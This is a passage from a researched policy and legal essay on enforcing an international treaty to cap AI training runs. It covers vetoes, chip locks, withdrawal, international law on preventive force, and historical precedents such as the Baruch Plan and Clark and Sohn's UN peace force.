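China would still have its own intelligence and everything the technical body knows, since that body may not withhold information from either power. China could also impose its own sanctions, or attack under Article XII, which requires nobody's consent. The veto therefore blocks the council's peaceful measures but leaves the most violent option available. If China did attack, it could veto any finding against itself in the review. The United States, which has nuclear weapons, would decide for itself whether the attack had been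 "measured".

The veto would also be a problem if the accused country were innocent. If the American site held only weather models and China bombed it on bad intelligence, China could veto any attempt by the council to condemn it. The United States would have a strong interest in inviting the inspectors in, and probably would if it trusted them not to steal its secrets. But a guilty government and an innocent one with military secrets would both have reason to refuse, so a refusal would not be strong evidence of guilt.

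The book's draft works better in theory, because a majority could order the inspection and find the United States in violation. Other governments would then know that the accusation rested on more than China's word. But inspectors could enter only if American officials admitted them, and both drafts require the inspected state to approve the team's members.

Declared sites are easier to control. In the November version, a run above 10²² FLOP may not start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both approved it in writing, so cheating there would quickly become obvious. Scher and colleagues also list stronger measures that they left out of the treaty to keep it minimal. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or require new chips to have locks that disable them unless several countries keep renewing their approval. They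 could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it. Scher and colleagues suggest these measures for use against a state that withdraws, but they would also work against a council member, without bombing. They would not work on chips that a government hid before the treaty began, because those chips would have no switches or locks.

### States that refuse to join or decide to leave

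Article I obliges members to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in states that have not joined the treaty, so a member could comply by not interfering. The treaty would encourage members to spy on those projects but not require it. If one member bombed a data center in a non-member state, that state's allies inside the treaty would be bound not to impede the attack, provided it was a reasonable measure. The treaty would not restrict how the attacked state retaliated.

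MIRI proposes to deal with countries that refuse to join mainly by denying them chips. Members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to these countries without special approval. They would also ban imports of AI services from them and pressure researchers not to move there. Researchers who worked on forbidden projects abroad would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing, and poorer ones would get technical help and have richer members pay part of their costs. If these measures failed, members would escalate from sanctions to cyber sabotage and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

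The chip embargo could make force unnecessary against most holdouts. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined the treaty, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips it already had would gradually wear out. A country with few chips poses little threat unless algorithms improve a great deal. Countries that already own huge numbers of chips, above all the United States and China, could ignore an embargo for a while, so MIRI considers it vital that they join. The worst case for the treaty is a powerful member that cheats or leaves.

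A state may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal.

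For the United States, leaving would mean dismantling most of its AI industry. A government desperate enough to leave would be more likely to keep the chips and dare the others to act, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions to go on building nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite that case as a sign of how hard withdrawal is to manage. Their rule makes clear when a departing state has become a target, which may deter some governments. It could also lead a government considering withdrawal to hide its chips before giving notice.

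### How other proposals handle enforcement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it has no clause about force. Each government would enforce the ban at home and report suspected violators to the Security Council. Members would negotiate later over an agency to verify compliance, and would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. A state could leave six months after giving notice, and the draft does not require it to give up its chips first.

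Miotti would also require every government to prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before, or immediately after, it crossed the limit. A government that controls the site can stop a run in minutes by cutting the power, so a tested plan should be enough to deal with a disobedient company. But it would not help if the government itself wanted the run to continue. The Security Council would then have to decide whether to act, and a permanent member or its close ally could expect a veto to protect it. Other states would then have only the powers they had before the treaty.

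*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti's campaign group ControlAI, puts national action first. Governments would begin by passing laws and setting up institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Independent national agencies would license models above a certain size, and the laws would ban AIs that improve other AIs. International institutions would come in a second phase, to keep those controls from collapsing. This order makes sense for companies, since national regulators can already inspect and punish them. But it postpones the question of what to do about a government that won't regulate, which Article XII addresses.

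*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommended a conditional treaty, under which development could continue unless the risks became unacceptable. According to the announcement *New AI safety treaty paper out*, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and security, and would have the authority to pause a project. The treaty would ideally cover military projects too. This approach has an advantage for enforcement, because a government that expects to resume development after an audit has less reason to cheat than one facing a ban that might last decades. But an institute can stop a project only if the host government obeys its order or makes the developer obey it, and an army is less likely to comply than a company.

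The proposal *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* splits the power to intervene between an international body and individual states, to prevent the body, or anyone else, from becoming a tyrant. The body would control access to computing and models, and could halt a dangerous project by cutting off its access. States would keep separate powers, from shared off-switches up to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. As in MIRI's drafts, one government could make the final decision to use force. But the off-switches would come first, and they could stop a run within the 2.9 days of the example without killing anyone. Governments would have to accept that foreigners could turn off computers on which their hospitals, banks and armed forces might depend.

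## Who could lawfully authorize preventive force?

MIRI's draft treaty justifies attacks on AI projects by the right of self-defense. If lawyers accept that, every state already has the right to bomb a project close to superintelligence, and the treaty only regulates how states use that right. Otherwise, permission has to come from the Security Council, the General Assembly or the target state.

### The ban on force

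Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Most lawyers think this covers even an hour-long airstrike, though an advocate of airstrikes might argue that such a raid takes no territory and topples no government. The drafters added the words about territory and independence to reassure small states, and they meant the phrase about the UN's purposes to close the gaps.

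The ban also covers threats. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using that force would be illegal. This poses a legal difficulty for Yudkowsky's plan and for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which both rely on threats.

Training a powerful model breaks no general rule of international law. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that states may arm themselves as they like, apart from limits they have accepted. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) finds "glaring inadequacies" in how the law regulates peacetime military preparations, especially those involving disruptive technologies. Without a treaty, then, a state that bombed a foreign training run would probably be breaking international law to stop a lawful project.

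### How early may a state defend itself?

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, it requires a state to wait for the attack. Many lawyers and governments think an older right survived the Charter, allowing a state to strike first when an attack is imminent.

The usual test for that right comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837 American sympathizers were using the boat to supply rebels against British rule in Canada. Forces from Canada crossed into the United States at night, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. In a note of 24 April 1841, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster told Britain it had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable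 or excessive.

*The Merits of the Case* describes how one historian divided the formula into necessity, proportionality and imminence. The historian doubted that the raid had met these requirements, though many scholars think it did. The Nuremberg tribunal applied the formula when it rejected Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway in self-defense.

In September 2002, a year after the 11 September attacks, the Bush administration claimed a wider right to use force. Its National Security Strategy argued that the idea of imminence had to change because terrorists and hostile states could strike without visible preparation. Under the strategy, a grave enough threat could justify action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The strategy called this pre-emption, although force against an attack of unknown date is preventive. The same reasoning would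 apply to superintelligence almost unchanged, since the feared harm is even greater and the warning might be shorter.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a panel to study such threats in November 2003, months after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq on a disputed legal basis. In its report, *A more secure world* (2004), the panel accepted that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. It said a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorize force, the panel reasoned, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to ask again later. The panel rejected a right to act alone against distant dangers because every state could then claim it.

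The panel did want the Council to be less passive, and thought it might have to act earlier and more decisively against terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, according to UN News' *High-level panel named by Annan proposes far-reaching changes to bolster UN* (2004).

The panel's claim that there would be time fits AI badly, because it assumes that a distant danger becomes visibly imminent before it does any harm. If a model could become dangerous without anyone noticing, a strike might go from being too early to being too late without ever meeting Webster's test. The panel's other argument still holds, though. The United States and China could each use this reasoning to justify attacking the other today, and a rule that let both attack would hardly make anyone safer.

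### Could a training run be an imminent armed attack?

Even a perfectly timed strike would be self-defence only if there were an armed attack to forestall. If the fear is that developers will lose control of their system, nobody is planning an attack. The International Court of Justice considered intention in a 2003 case, when it examined whether Iran had laid a mine intending to hit American ships. Lawyers dispute how much intention matters, but it is hard to describe an accident that would also kill the people who caused it as an armed attack by them.

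The self-defense case is stronger against a government that wants superintelligence in order to dominate others. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that pursuing such dominance "can be considered an act of war". It says that the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues mistake self-defense for aggression when they call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". But Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an armed attack, and states have long sought dominance through fleets and missiles without giving their rivals a legal right to strike first. Rivals would have a serious claim to self-defense if a government announced that it would use a nearly finished model to disable their nuclear forces.

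Corn and Jensen (2023) are among the few lawyers who have considered AI development itself. In *“Attacking” Big Data*, they asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. In their summary in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, they conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defense. They were considering military and economic competition, not human extinction, so they do not answer Yudkowsky directly. Other scholars mostly discuss AI weapons. Some would allow a state to act against a latent threat from such weapons before an attack is imminent, though they admit this proposal is controversial. Others think the existing rules need little change.

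The most promising argument for a strike is that imminence should depend on the last chance to act. The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed in 2012 that states weigh, among other things, whether they will have another opportunity to prevent an attack. For AI, that opportunity might end when a developer finishes a model and copies it elsewhere. But Bethlehem was writing about armed groups that attack people. His test gives a state more freedom over when to act, but it still requires an attack to prevent.

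An attacker would also struggle to prove its case. The Stanley Center, a US policy organization, notes that a state striking pre-emptively bears the burden of showing that the attack it feared was real and imminent. Photographs of a data center would not show this in the way that photographs of missiles being fueled might. Bombing the data center would also destroy the unfinished model, which is the evidence investigators would most need to examine.

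If the builder is a private company, the attacker might invoke the contested "unwilling or unable" doctrine. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) describes the doctrine as allowing a victim to use force against a group in another country if that country will not or cannot deal with the group. But the group must have carried out an armed attack, and a company that is only training a model has not.

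International law has a separate plea for accidents, called necessity. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and Britain bombed the wreck, which lay outside British territorial waters, to burn the oil. Liberia did not protest. A state pleading necessity must show a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that even a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

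Necessity comes closer to Yudkowsky's argument than self-defense does, but an attacker would still have to establish that disaster was certain. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking the most basic norms of international law, which lawyers generally take to include the ban on aggression. Britain's case was different because it bombed an abandoned ship, not another country's territory.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

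Cyber sabotage may not need either of the Charter's exceptions. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting training data would probably not count as force, and that most cyber operations do not. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, is a harder case because many lawyers call it a use of force, although no state has officially said so.

Sabotage can still violate the rule against coercing a state on matters it is free to decide for itself. According to the Lieber Institute summary, this depends largely on whether the saboteur intends to dictate the other government's actions. A saboteur who is enforcing a limit on AI has that intent.

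A treaty would help because a member that trained a forbidden model would be in breach of it, and injured members could respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be illegal. They could not claim a breach by a state that had never joined.

### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council could plainly authorize a preventive strike. Under Article 39 it may act on any "threat to the peace", and it has read those words broadly. In 2014 it found that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat, although it authorized no force. Under Article 42 it may use force if it considers that sanctions "would be inadequate", so it need not try them first. Its decisions bind every UN member, including those outside an AI treaty.

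Scher and colleagues cite these powers as a precedent for Protective Actions, but the powers belong to the Council and not to single states.

A Security Council proposal to use force needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto. The United Nations Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it decides on force under Chapter VII. The United States and China could therefore each veto a strike on their own data centers.

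Removing the veto would require the consent of all five countries that hold it. The 2004 panel saw no practical way to change the veto and instead urged those countries to limit its use to matters where vital interests were "genuinely at stake". That would not help much with AI, since a government that expects superintelligence to decide its future will consider its project a vital interest. The panel also proposed that members state their positions publicly before the formal vote. A permanent member would then have to explain its opposition, but could still veto.

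Even if the Council had no vetoes, its legal approval would not make a preventive strike more likely to succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the nuclear weapons of China and the United States as a reason to doubt that either could eliminate the other's AI program by striking its data centers.

The Council's enforcement would be selective. Because any permanent member can veto a resolution, the Council could be useful only against a country that none of them wanted to protect. If the United States and China agreed on a cap and the other three permanent members went along, the Council could order a holdout to stop and authorize force if it refused.

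### What the General Assembly can do

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the United States and its allies wanted a way around Soviet vetoes in the Security Council, and the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution. Under the resolution, the Assembly can take up a crisis when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Council from acting. The Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours if any nine Council members or a majority of all UN members call for it, and no permanent member can veto the call.

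The UN General Assembly could, by a two-thirds majority, condemn a training run and recommend that states stop selling chips to the country responsible. It could also send monitors if that country agreed to admit them. After Britain and France blocked the Security Council from acting on the Suez crisis in 1956, the Assembly created a peacekeeping force, which entered Egypt with Egypt's consent.

But the Assembly can only recommend. The 1950 resolution also provides for armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for the broader category of a threat to the peace, which is the most that a training run would normally be. Even a two-thirds vote for an airstrike would therefore go beyond the resolution's terms, and many lawyers doubt that a recommendation could legalize force that the Charter otherwise forbids. The vote could still give a coalition political support,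 but it might not change the target's behavior. Russia stayed in Ukraine after 141 states backed an Assembly demand in March 2022 that it withdraw.

States that formed a regional alliance would still need Security Council authorization, because Article 53 of the UN Charter requires it for enforcement by regional bodies.

### Why a new treaty cannot bind outsiders

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The members of an AI treaty could cap their own training, refuse to sell chips to outsiders and promise not to help them, but their agreement could not give them a right to bomb a state that had not joined.

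Members under MIRI's draft promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, which could stop one member from complaining about another's strike on a non-member. The non-member could still call the strike aggression and defend itself, and the Security Council would be free to agree. Article 103 of the UN Charter reinforces this by making UN members' Charter duties override any conflicting treaty.

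A widely accepted ban might eventually become customary law, which can bind states that never signed the treaty. That would oblige states to stop training, but it would not authorize anyone to bomb those that continued. Customary law also usually takes longer to form than a company takes to train a model.

### Can a state consent in advance to an attack?

The legal argument for preventive force is stronger against treaty members, because force that a government accepts on its own territory does not violate Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and governments often invite foreign troops. The difficulty is that a government might accept intervention in a treaty, and then it or its successor might object years later when the intervention is about to begin. Some lawyers think a sovereign state can bind itself in this way. Others think it can always withdraw its consent, which would make the clause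 useless against a member that objects.

Cyprus shows how such a clause can go wrong. At independence in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. Article IV reserved to each of the three guarantors the right to take "action" with the "sole aim" of restoring the settlement if someone breached it and they could not act together. The treaty did not specify whether "action" included force. Cyprus argued that the UN Charter ruled that out.

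On 15 July 1974, officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president. Turkey invaded five days later, citing Article IV of the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee. The coup government soon fell, but Turkey attacked again in August and occupied more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention but did not rule on what Article IV meant.

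MIRI's draft avoids the ambiguity by naming military action, but, like the Cyprus treaty, it relies on limiting the attacker's purpose. Cyprus suggests that such a limit may not restrain a government that judges for itself when it has achieved that purpose. China or the United States could similarly bomb one cluster and then decide that the nearby power stations and chip plants were part of the threat.

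Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The heads of state must decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, so no neighbor can invade on its own judgment. Lawyers still disagree about whether the members' advance consent removes the need for Security Council approval under Article 53 of the UN Charter. In 2005 the Union accepted that it should have that approval, though in an emergency it might come afterward.

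Governments have never used Article 4(h). They came closest in December 2015, when the African Union's Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops to protect civilians in Burundi. The Council gave Burundi's government 96 hours to accept the troops and threatened to recommend intervention if it refused. President Pierre Nkurunziza said his country would fight them. The following month, African leaders declined to send the troops without Burundi's consent. An AI coalition would find it much harder to confront a nuclear power than African leaders found it to confront Burundi, which had accepted Article 4(h).

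An AI treaty modeled on Article 4(h), with a collective vote required before any attack, would at least be easier to defend than MIRI's version. Consent would be most doubtful for former members, which could still be attacked under MIRI's version.

Consent is more useful if members act on it before a dispute begins, for example by accepting the chip locks that Scher and colleagues suggest. If other countries later refused to renew their approval, they would be carrying out an agreed procedure and would probably not be using force.

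## Which earlier plans gave an international body forces to enforce disarmament?

MIRI's draft treaty leaves any use of force to its member governments. Between 1919 and 1961, a French statesman, a Welsh coal heir, two American lawyers and the US government proposed that an international body should have its own forces, or at least a firm claim on its members' forces. Two American plans from 1946 relied on other means, but they are the closest parallel to AI because they dealt with a dangerous technology in which one country was ahead and others were likely to catch up. Governments never carried out any of these plans.

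### Léon Bourgeois and the League of Nations

At the Paris peace conference of 1919, the French delegate Léon Bourgeois proposed that member states supply the League of Nations with military contingents, that a permanent international general staff plan how to use them, and that the League inspect every member's armaments. The League could have sent this force against a state that went to war in breach of its obligations. When other delegates resisted, Bourgeois tried to save at least the planning staff.

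Britain and the United States rejected France's proposal for a League of Nations army. According to *Formal commission is established on the League of Nations*, they suspected that France really wanted a permanent armed coalition against Germany. Neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress would give up its say over where its country's forces went. President Woodrow Wilson also objected that an international army would merely replace national militarism with international militarism. The League ended up with a commission that gave military advice and a council that could recommend how many troops each member should send, though members were free to ignore the recommendation.

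### Lord Davies's international police

David Davies, a Liberal politician, thought Bourgeois had overlooked the importance of weapons. He argued that a League army equipped like any other would need to be enormous to defeat a great power. In *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930), he proposed that national armies go back to the kinds of weapons they had before 1914. Only an international police force under the League's authority would have bombers, tanks, submarines and poison gas, so it could be fairly small and still win.

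Davies wanted the force to act for a tribunal that could settle every kind of dispute, including demands to change old treaties. Otherwise the force would just defend the borders that the winners of the last war had drawn. He founded the New Commonwealth Society in 1932 to promote the idea, and Winston Churchill later led its British section. In its 1935 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised to propose an international air police force, but it lost the election.

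No government adopted the whole scheme. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and Germany was openly rearming, so the countries Davies needed to persuade wanted more bombers of their own. His plan also required them to hand over their best weapons before they had seen the police force protect anyone.

### The Tardieu Plan

The French war minister, André Tardieu, surprised the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva in February 1932 by publishing a plan before the general debate had begun. Under the proposals of the French Delegation (1932), the treatment of a military aircraft would depend on its unladen weight, with limits that experts would set later:

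- National air forces would keep the lightest aircraft in all circumstances.
- A state could own medium aircraft only if it promised to lend them to the League for joint action against an aggressor. The League would inspect them permanently.
- States would transfer the heaviest bombers to the League, which would decide where to station them and organize their command.

A state could likewise keep heavy long-range artillery, large warships and large submarines only if it agreed to put them at the League's disposal. Because airliners could be turned into bombers, an international service would run the large ones, and the League could requisition them.

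The League would also have a police force, made up of national contingents, to occupy places where war threatened. France offered a brigade, a light naval division, and reconnaissance and fighter aircraft. Members would have to send further troops to help any victim of aggression, and more of them if the war was close to home. France promised a brigade for a war outside Europe, a division for one inside it, and additional forces if the aggressor shared a border with France. These terms were realistic about when countries are willing to fight, but they also meant the League would be strongest against Germany.

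A country that suffered an illegal bombing could take back all its aircraft simply by notifying the League. It would be hard to deny a victim that right. But if each side claimed that the other had bombed first, the League could lose much of its air strength in the first days of a war.

Reactions to Tardieu's plan were mostly hostile. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reports an Italian joke that Tardieu, faced with 57 armed states, had proposed creating a 58th. Lord Cecil, one of the League's British founders, said the plan "starts at the wrong end" because France should first state which weapons it would give up. The Spectator also found no offer to reduce French arms. Time predicted that the United States would never lend its forces to the League, and noted that the plan resembled the capitalist attack on Russia that Soviet propagandists were predicting.

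*France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French archives that support a British participant's claim that those who drafted the plan "did not mean to disarm at all". If so, the plan was insincere, but its logic was consistent. France would not reduce its forces until it could rely on somebody else's, and its critics would not build up the League's forces until France reduced its own. The plan also made all its provisions depend on compulsory arbitration and an agreed definition of aggression, neither of which governments had accepted, and suspended all obligations until every party had ratified. Germany walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the conference never recovered.

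### Warning time instead of punishment

After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, the United Nations set up a commission on how to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power and development agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, rejected both a simple ban on atomic weapons and a ban that relied on inspectors.

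Barnard and colleagues argued that a uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could produce bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run small research reactors and, later, power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" to make it hard to use in a weapon. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one of these power reactors might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

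Once the authority had this monopoly, any other uranium mine or plutonium plant would be illegal whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to guess at motives, because the plant's existence would itself be the "danger signal". (Under MIRI's treaty, anyone who breaks the training limits is likewise presumed to be aiming at superintelligence.) The authority's engineers would also understand the technology well enough to notice if someone was hiding something. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they might ask the International Court of Justice for access, much as police ask a judge for a warrant.

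The consultants did not think the authority could defend its plants against the countries around them. They wrote that a UN guard might be desirable but that "at most, it could be little more than a token." The main protection would come from spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations. If one country seized those on its territory, the others could take over similar plants on theirs, so they would not fall behind.

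The seizure would also give other countries time to react. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a history written for Congress, reports that the consultants expected a country to need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. One consultant imagined the ruler of a fictional Ruritania sending soldiers to expel the authority's staff from a plant. The other members would then go to war with conventional weapons, and their aircraft would bomb the plant first. The plan therefore still relied on national governments to use force after a clear violation. The report did not explain who would order the attack. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, attributes the omission to a wish not to imply mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu adds that the consultants regarded punishment as a political matter outside their job.

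A similar authority for AI would have two difficulties that the atomic one did not. First, a country that seized an atomic plant still had to produce the bomb material and build the weapons, whereas a country that seized an international data center would have working chips on the first day, perhaps with a half-trained model on them. Second, spreading the sites evenly lets countries respond to a rival's seizure by seizing data centers of their own, which protects them against the rival's advantage but not against an accident that kills everyone.

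### Baruch's sure punishment

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN. Baruch thought the consultants' plan was little more than a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was impossible. Baruch had first wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes refused to allow it. Wu suggests that this partly explains why Baruch insisted on making the atomic plan as secure as he could.

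In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He listed five offenses:

1. Possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally.
2. Possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb.
3. Seizing a plant that the authority owned or licensed.
4. Willfully interfering with the authority's work.
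5. Running a dangerous project without a license or contrary to its terms.

Under Baruch's plan, none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch justified this by saying there would be little time to act. He estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he told the delegates that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He conceded that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb, which suggests that the actual warning time would be somewhat longer.

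Baruch did not propose an international army, and he left the penalties for governments to settle. A later American memorandum would have let the Security Council decide how to respond, without the veto. It also suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" to include some preparations for an atomic attack, so that countries could respond in self-defense before anyone had used a bomb. MIRI's draft relies on self-defense in a similar way.

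Generals and diplomats in Washington doubted that this would work. Dwight Eisenhower and Chester Nimitz, who headed the US Army and Navy, questioned whether sanctions would be effective or acceptable, though the air force commander Carl Spaatz supported them. Acheson made the fullest objection in November 1946. Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him saying that nobody worried about a violation by a small country. Americans had the Soviet Union in mind. If it broke the treaty, the world would divide into Soviet and American blocs of roughly equal strength, which would go to war, as they might have done without a treaty. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk" and thought the UN forces envisaged in Article 43 of the Charter would be useless against a major power.

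Acheson still wanted an enforcement system but did not want the United States to rely heavily on it. That seems right. A vote without a veto might help a coalition form sooner and would prevent the violator from legally blocking enforcement. But it could not make the coalition stronger than the violator, and most countries would choose sides for reasons that had little to do with the treaty.

### The Soviet objections and the vote

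Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. The Soviet draft allowed three months for the destruction, after which governments would create a system of control.

Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so under the Soviet plan it would lose its advantage before anyone had inspected a Soviet laboratory. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its mines and plants to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs until the controls were working, a date Baruch never specified. Truman had written to him in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to keep its secrecy,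 which protected it while it built its own bomb.

Gromyko also objected to any weakening of the veto. The Americans were in a poor position to complain, since they had insisted on a veto themselves in 1945, partly because Congress would never have let an international body order US troops into action. The Soviet Union also wanted a veto because most UN members at the time leaned toward the United States, so Soviet diplomats could expect to lose a vote on punishment.

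The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on its first report on 30 December 1946. Kihss (1946), in *Creating the Postwar World*, reported that ten countries approved it, including its ban on vetoing punishments, and none opposed it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote was not decisive, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. The Council sent the question back to the commission in March 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

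Baruch's demand may have made failure more likely. Negotiators had been confusing the question of whether a great power could veto its own punishment with the question of whether it could obstruct inspectors. A Mexican amendment would have kept the veto out of the authority's own work (United Nations, 1946). In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control agency make some decisions by majority vote. The historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, whom Wu cites, thought the Americans could have used this offer to shift the argument to less sensitive issues, or at least to make the Soviets explain what they meant.

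This would probably not have produced a treaty. Soviet documents summarized in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Some Americans had also given up on an agreement and argued for a preventive war while only the United States had the bomb.

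### Clark and Sohn's peace force

In *World Peace Through World Law*, first published in 1958, Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed an article-by-article revision of the UN Charter. The United States and the Soviet Union both had thermonuclear weapons by then, and piecemeal control looked hopeless to Clark and Sohn. Under their plan, every country would disband its armed forces over ten years, after a period of preparation. A United Nations Peace Force would replace them, with 200,000 to 600,000 full-time professionals and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million. It would protect countries from attack and act against any that refused to disarm.

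Clark and Sohn's plan let countries keep police, but no more than two for every thousand inhabitants and never more than 500,000. Under that rule the United States of 1960, with about 180 million people, could have had 360,000 lightly armed officers. The UN would have tanks and aircraft. Clark and Sohn were applying Davies's principle that a modest force can keep order if nobody else has heavy weapons.

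They took the danger of such a force seriously and proposed several safeguards:

- The soldiers would be volunteers, and no more than 3 percent could come from any one country. The force would therefore need recruits from at least 34 countries.
- Units would be spread among UN bases around the world, so that no country or region held a large share of them.
- The military committee in charge would consist of five people from smaller countries, under the supervision of a civilian council.
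- The force would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate UN agency would keep a small stock, which the General Assembly could release only if a country had used a nuclear weapon or was about to.
- A bill of rights would restrict what the UN could do to individuals.

Countries with more people would have more votes in the General Assembly, up to 30 each, and no country would have a veto.

These rules would make a military coup difficult. An American or Russian general could not order troops from his own country to seize the force, because he would command hardly any. But some of the same rules would make the force slower and less effective in a war. Its commanders would have to assemble scattered units that spoke many languages, under a committee's direction, against an opponent that had been able to prepare at home. The safeguards also do little to prevent a misuse of the force that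 the Assembly has lawfully approved, so recruiting soldiers from 34 nations would not reassure a large country that feared being invaded on the majority's orders.

The book won much admiration from lawyers and peace campaigners, but no major government tried to enact its plan. The plan required the permanent members of the Security Council to agree to a new Charter that took away their armies and their vetoes.

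### The two plans of September 1961

For a short time the superpowers officially endorsed something similar. John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, negotiated for the United States with the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. On 20 September 1961 they issued a joint statement of principles for "general and complete disarmament". Countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and would supply agreed numbers of people to a UN peace force able to deter or suppress any illegal use of arms. They would disarm in stages, under international inspection, so that no country gained a military advantage at any point. The UN General Assembly welcomed the principles that December.

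McCloy and Zorin did not settle who would command the force. A 1962 Soviet draft treaty proposed national contingents under the Security Council, with Western, socialist and neutral countries sharing command equally. This would have brought the veto back within the command, since each group could have withheld its agreement.

They also failed to agree on inspection. McCloy wanted to verify the forces that countries kept as well as the weapons they destroyed, because an inspector who watches a country destroy 100 missiles doesn't learn whether it has 200 more. Zorin refused because the Soviet government regarded inspection of its remaining arms as espionage.

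*Freedom from War*, which the US State Department published the same month, described the American version in three stages. The United States and the Soviet Union would first reduce their armed forces to 2.1 million people each and begin cutting their nuclear arsenals. The UN Peace Force would form during the second stage, while both countries still had substantial forces. In the last stage, disarmament would continue and the Peace Force would grow until no state had the military power to challenge it. President John F. Kennedy presented the program to the General Assembly on 25 September.

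Talks on these ideas opened in Geneva in March 1962, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspection or on which weapons to cut first. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, they turned to narrower agreements that needed no international army, beginning with a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963.

### Why nobody would go first

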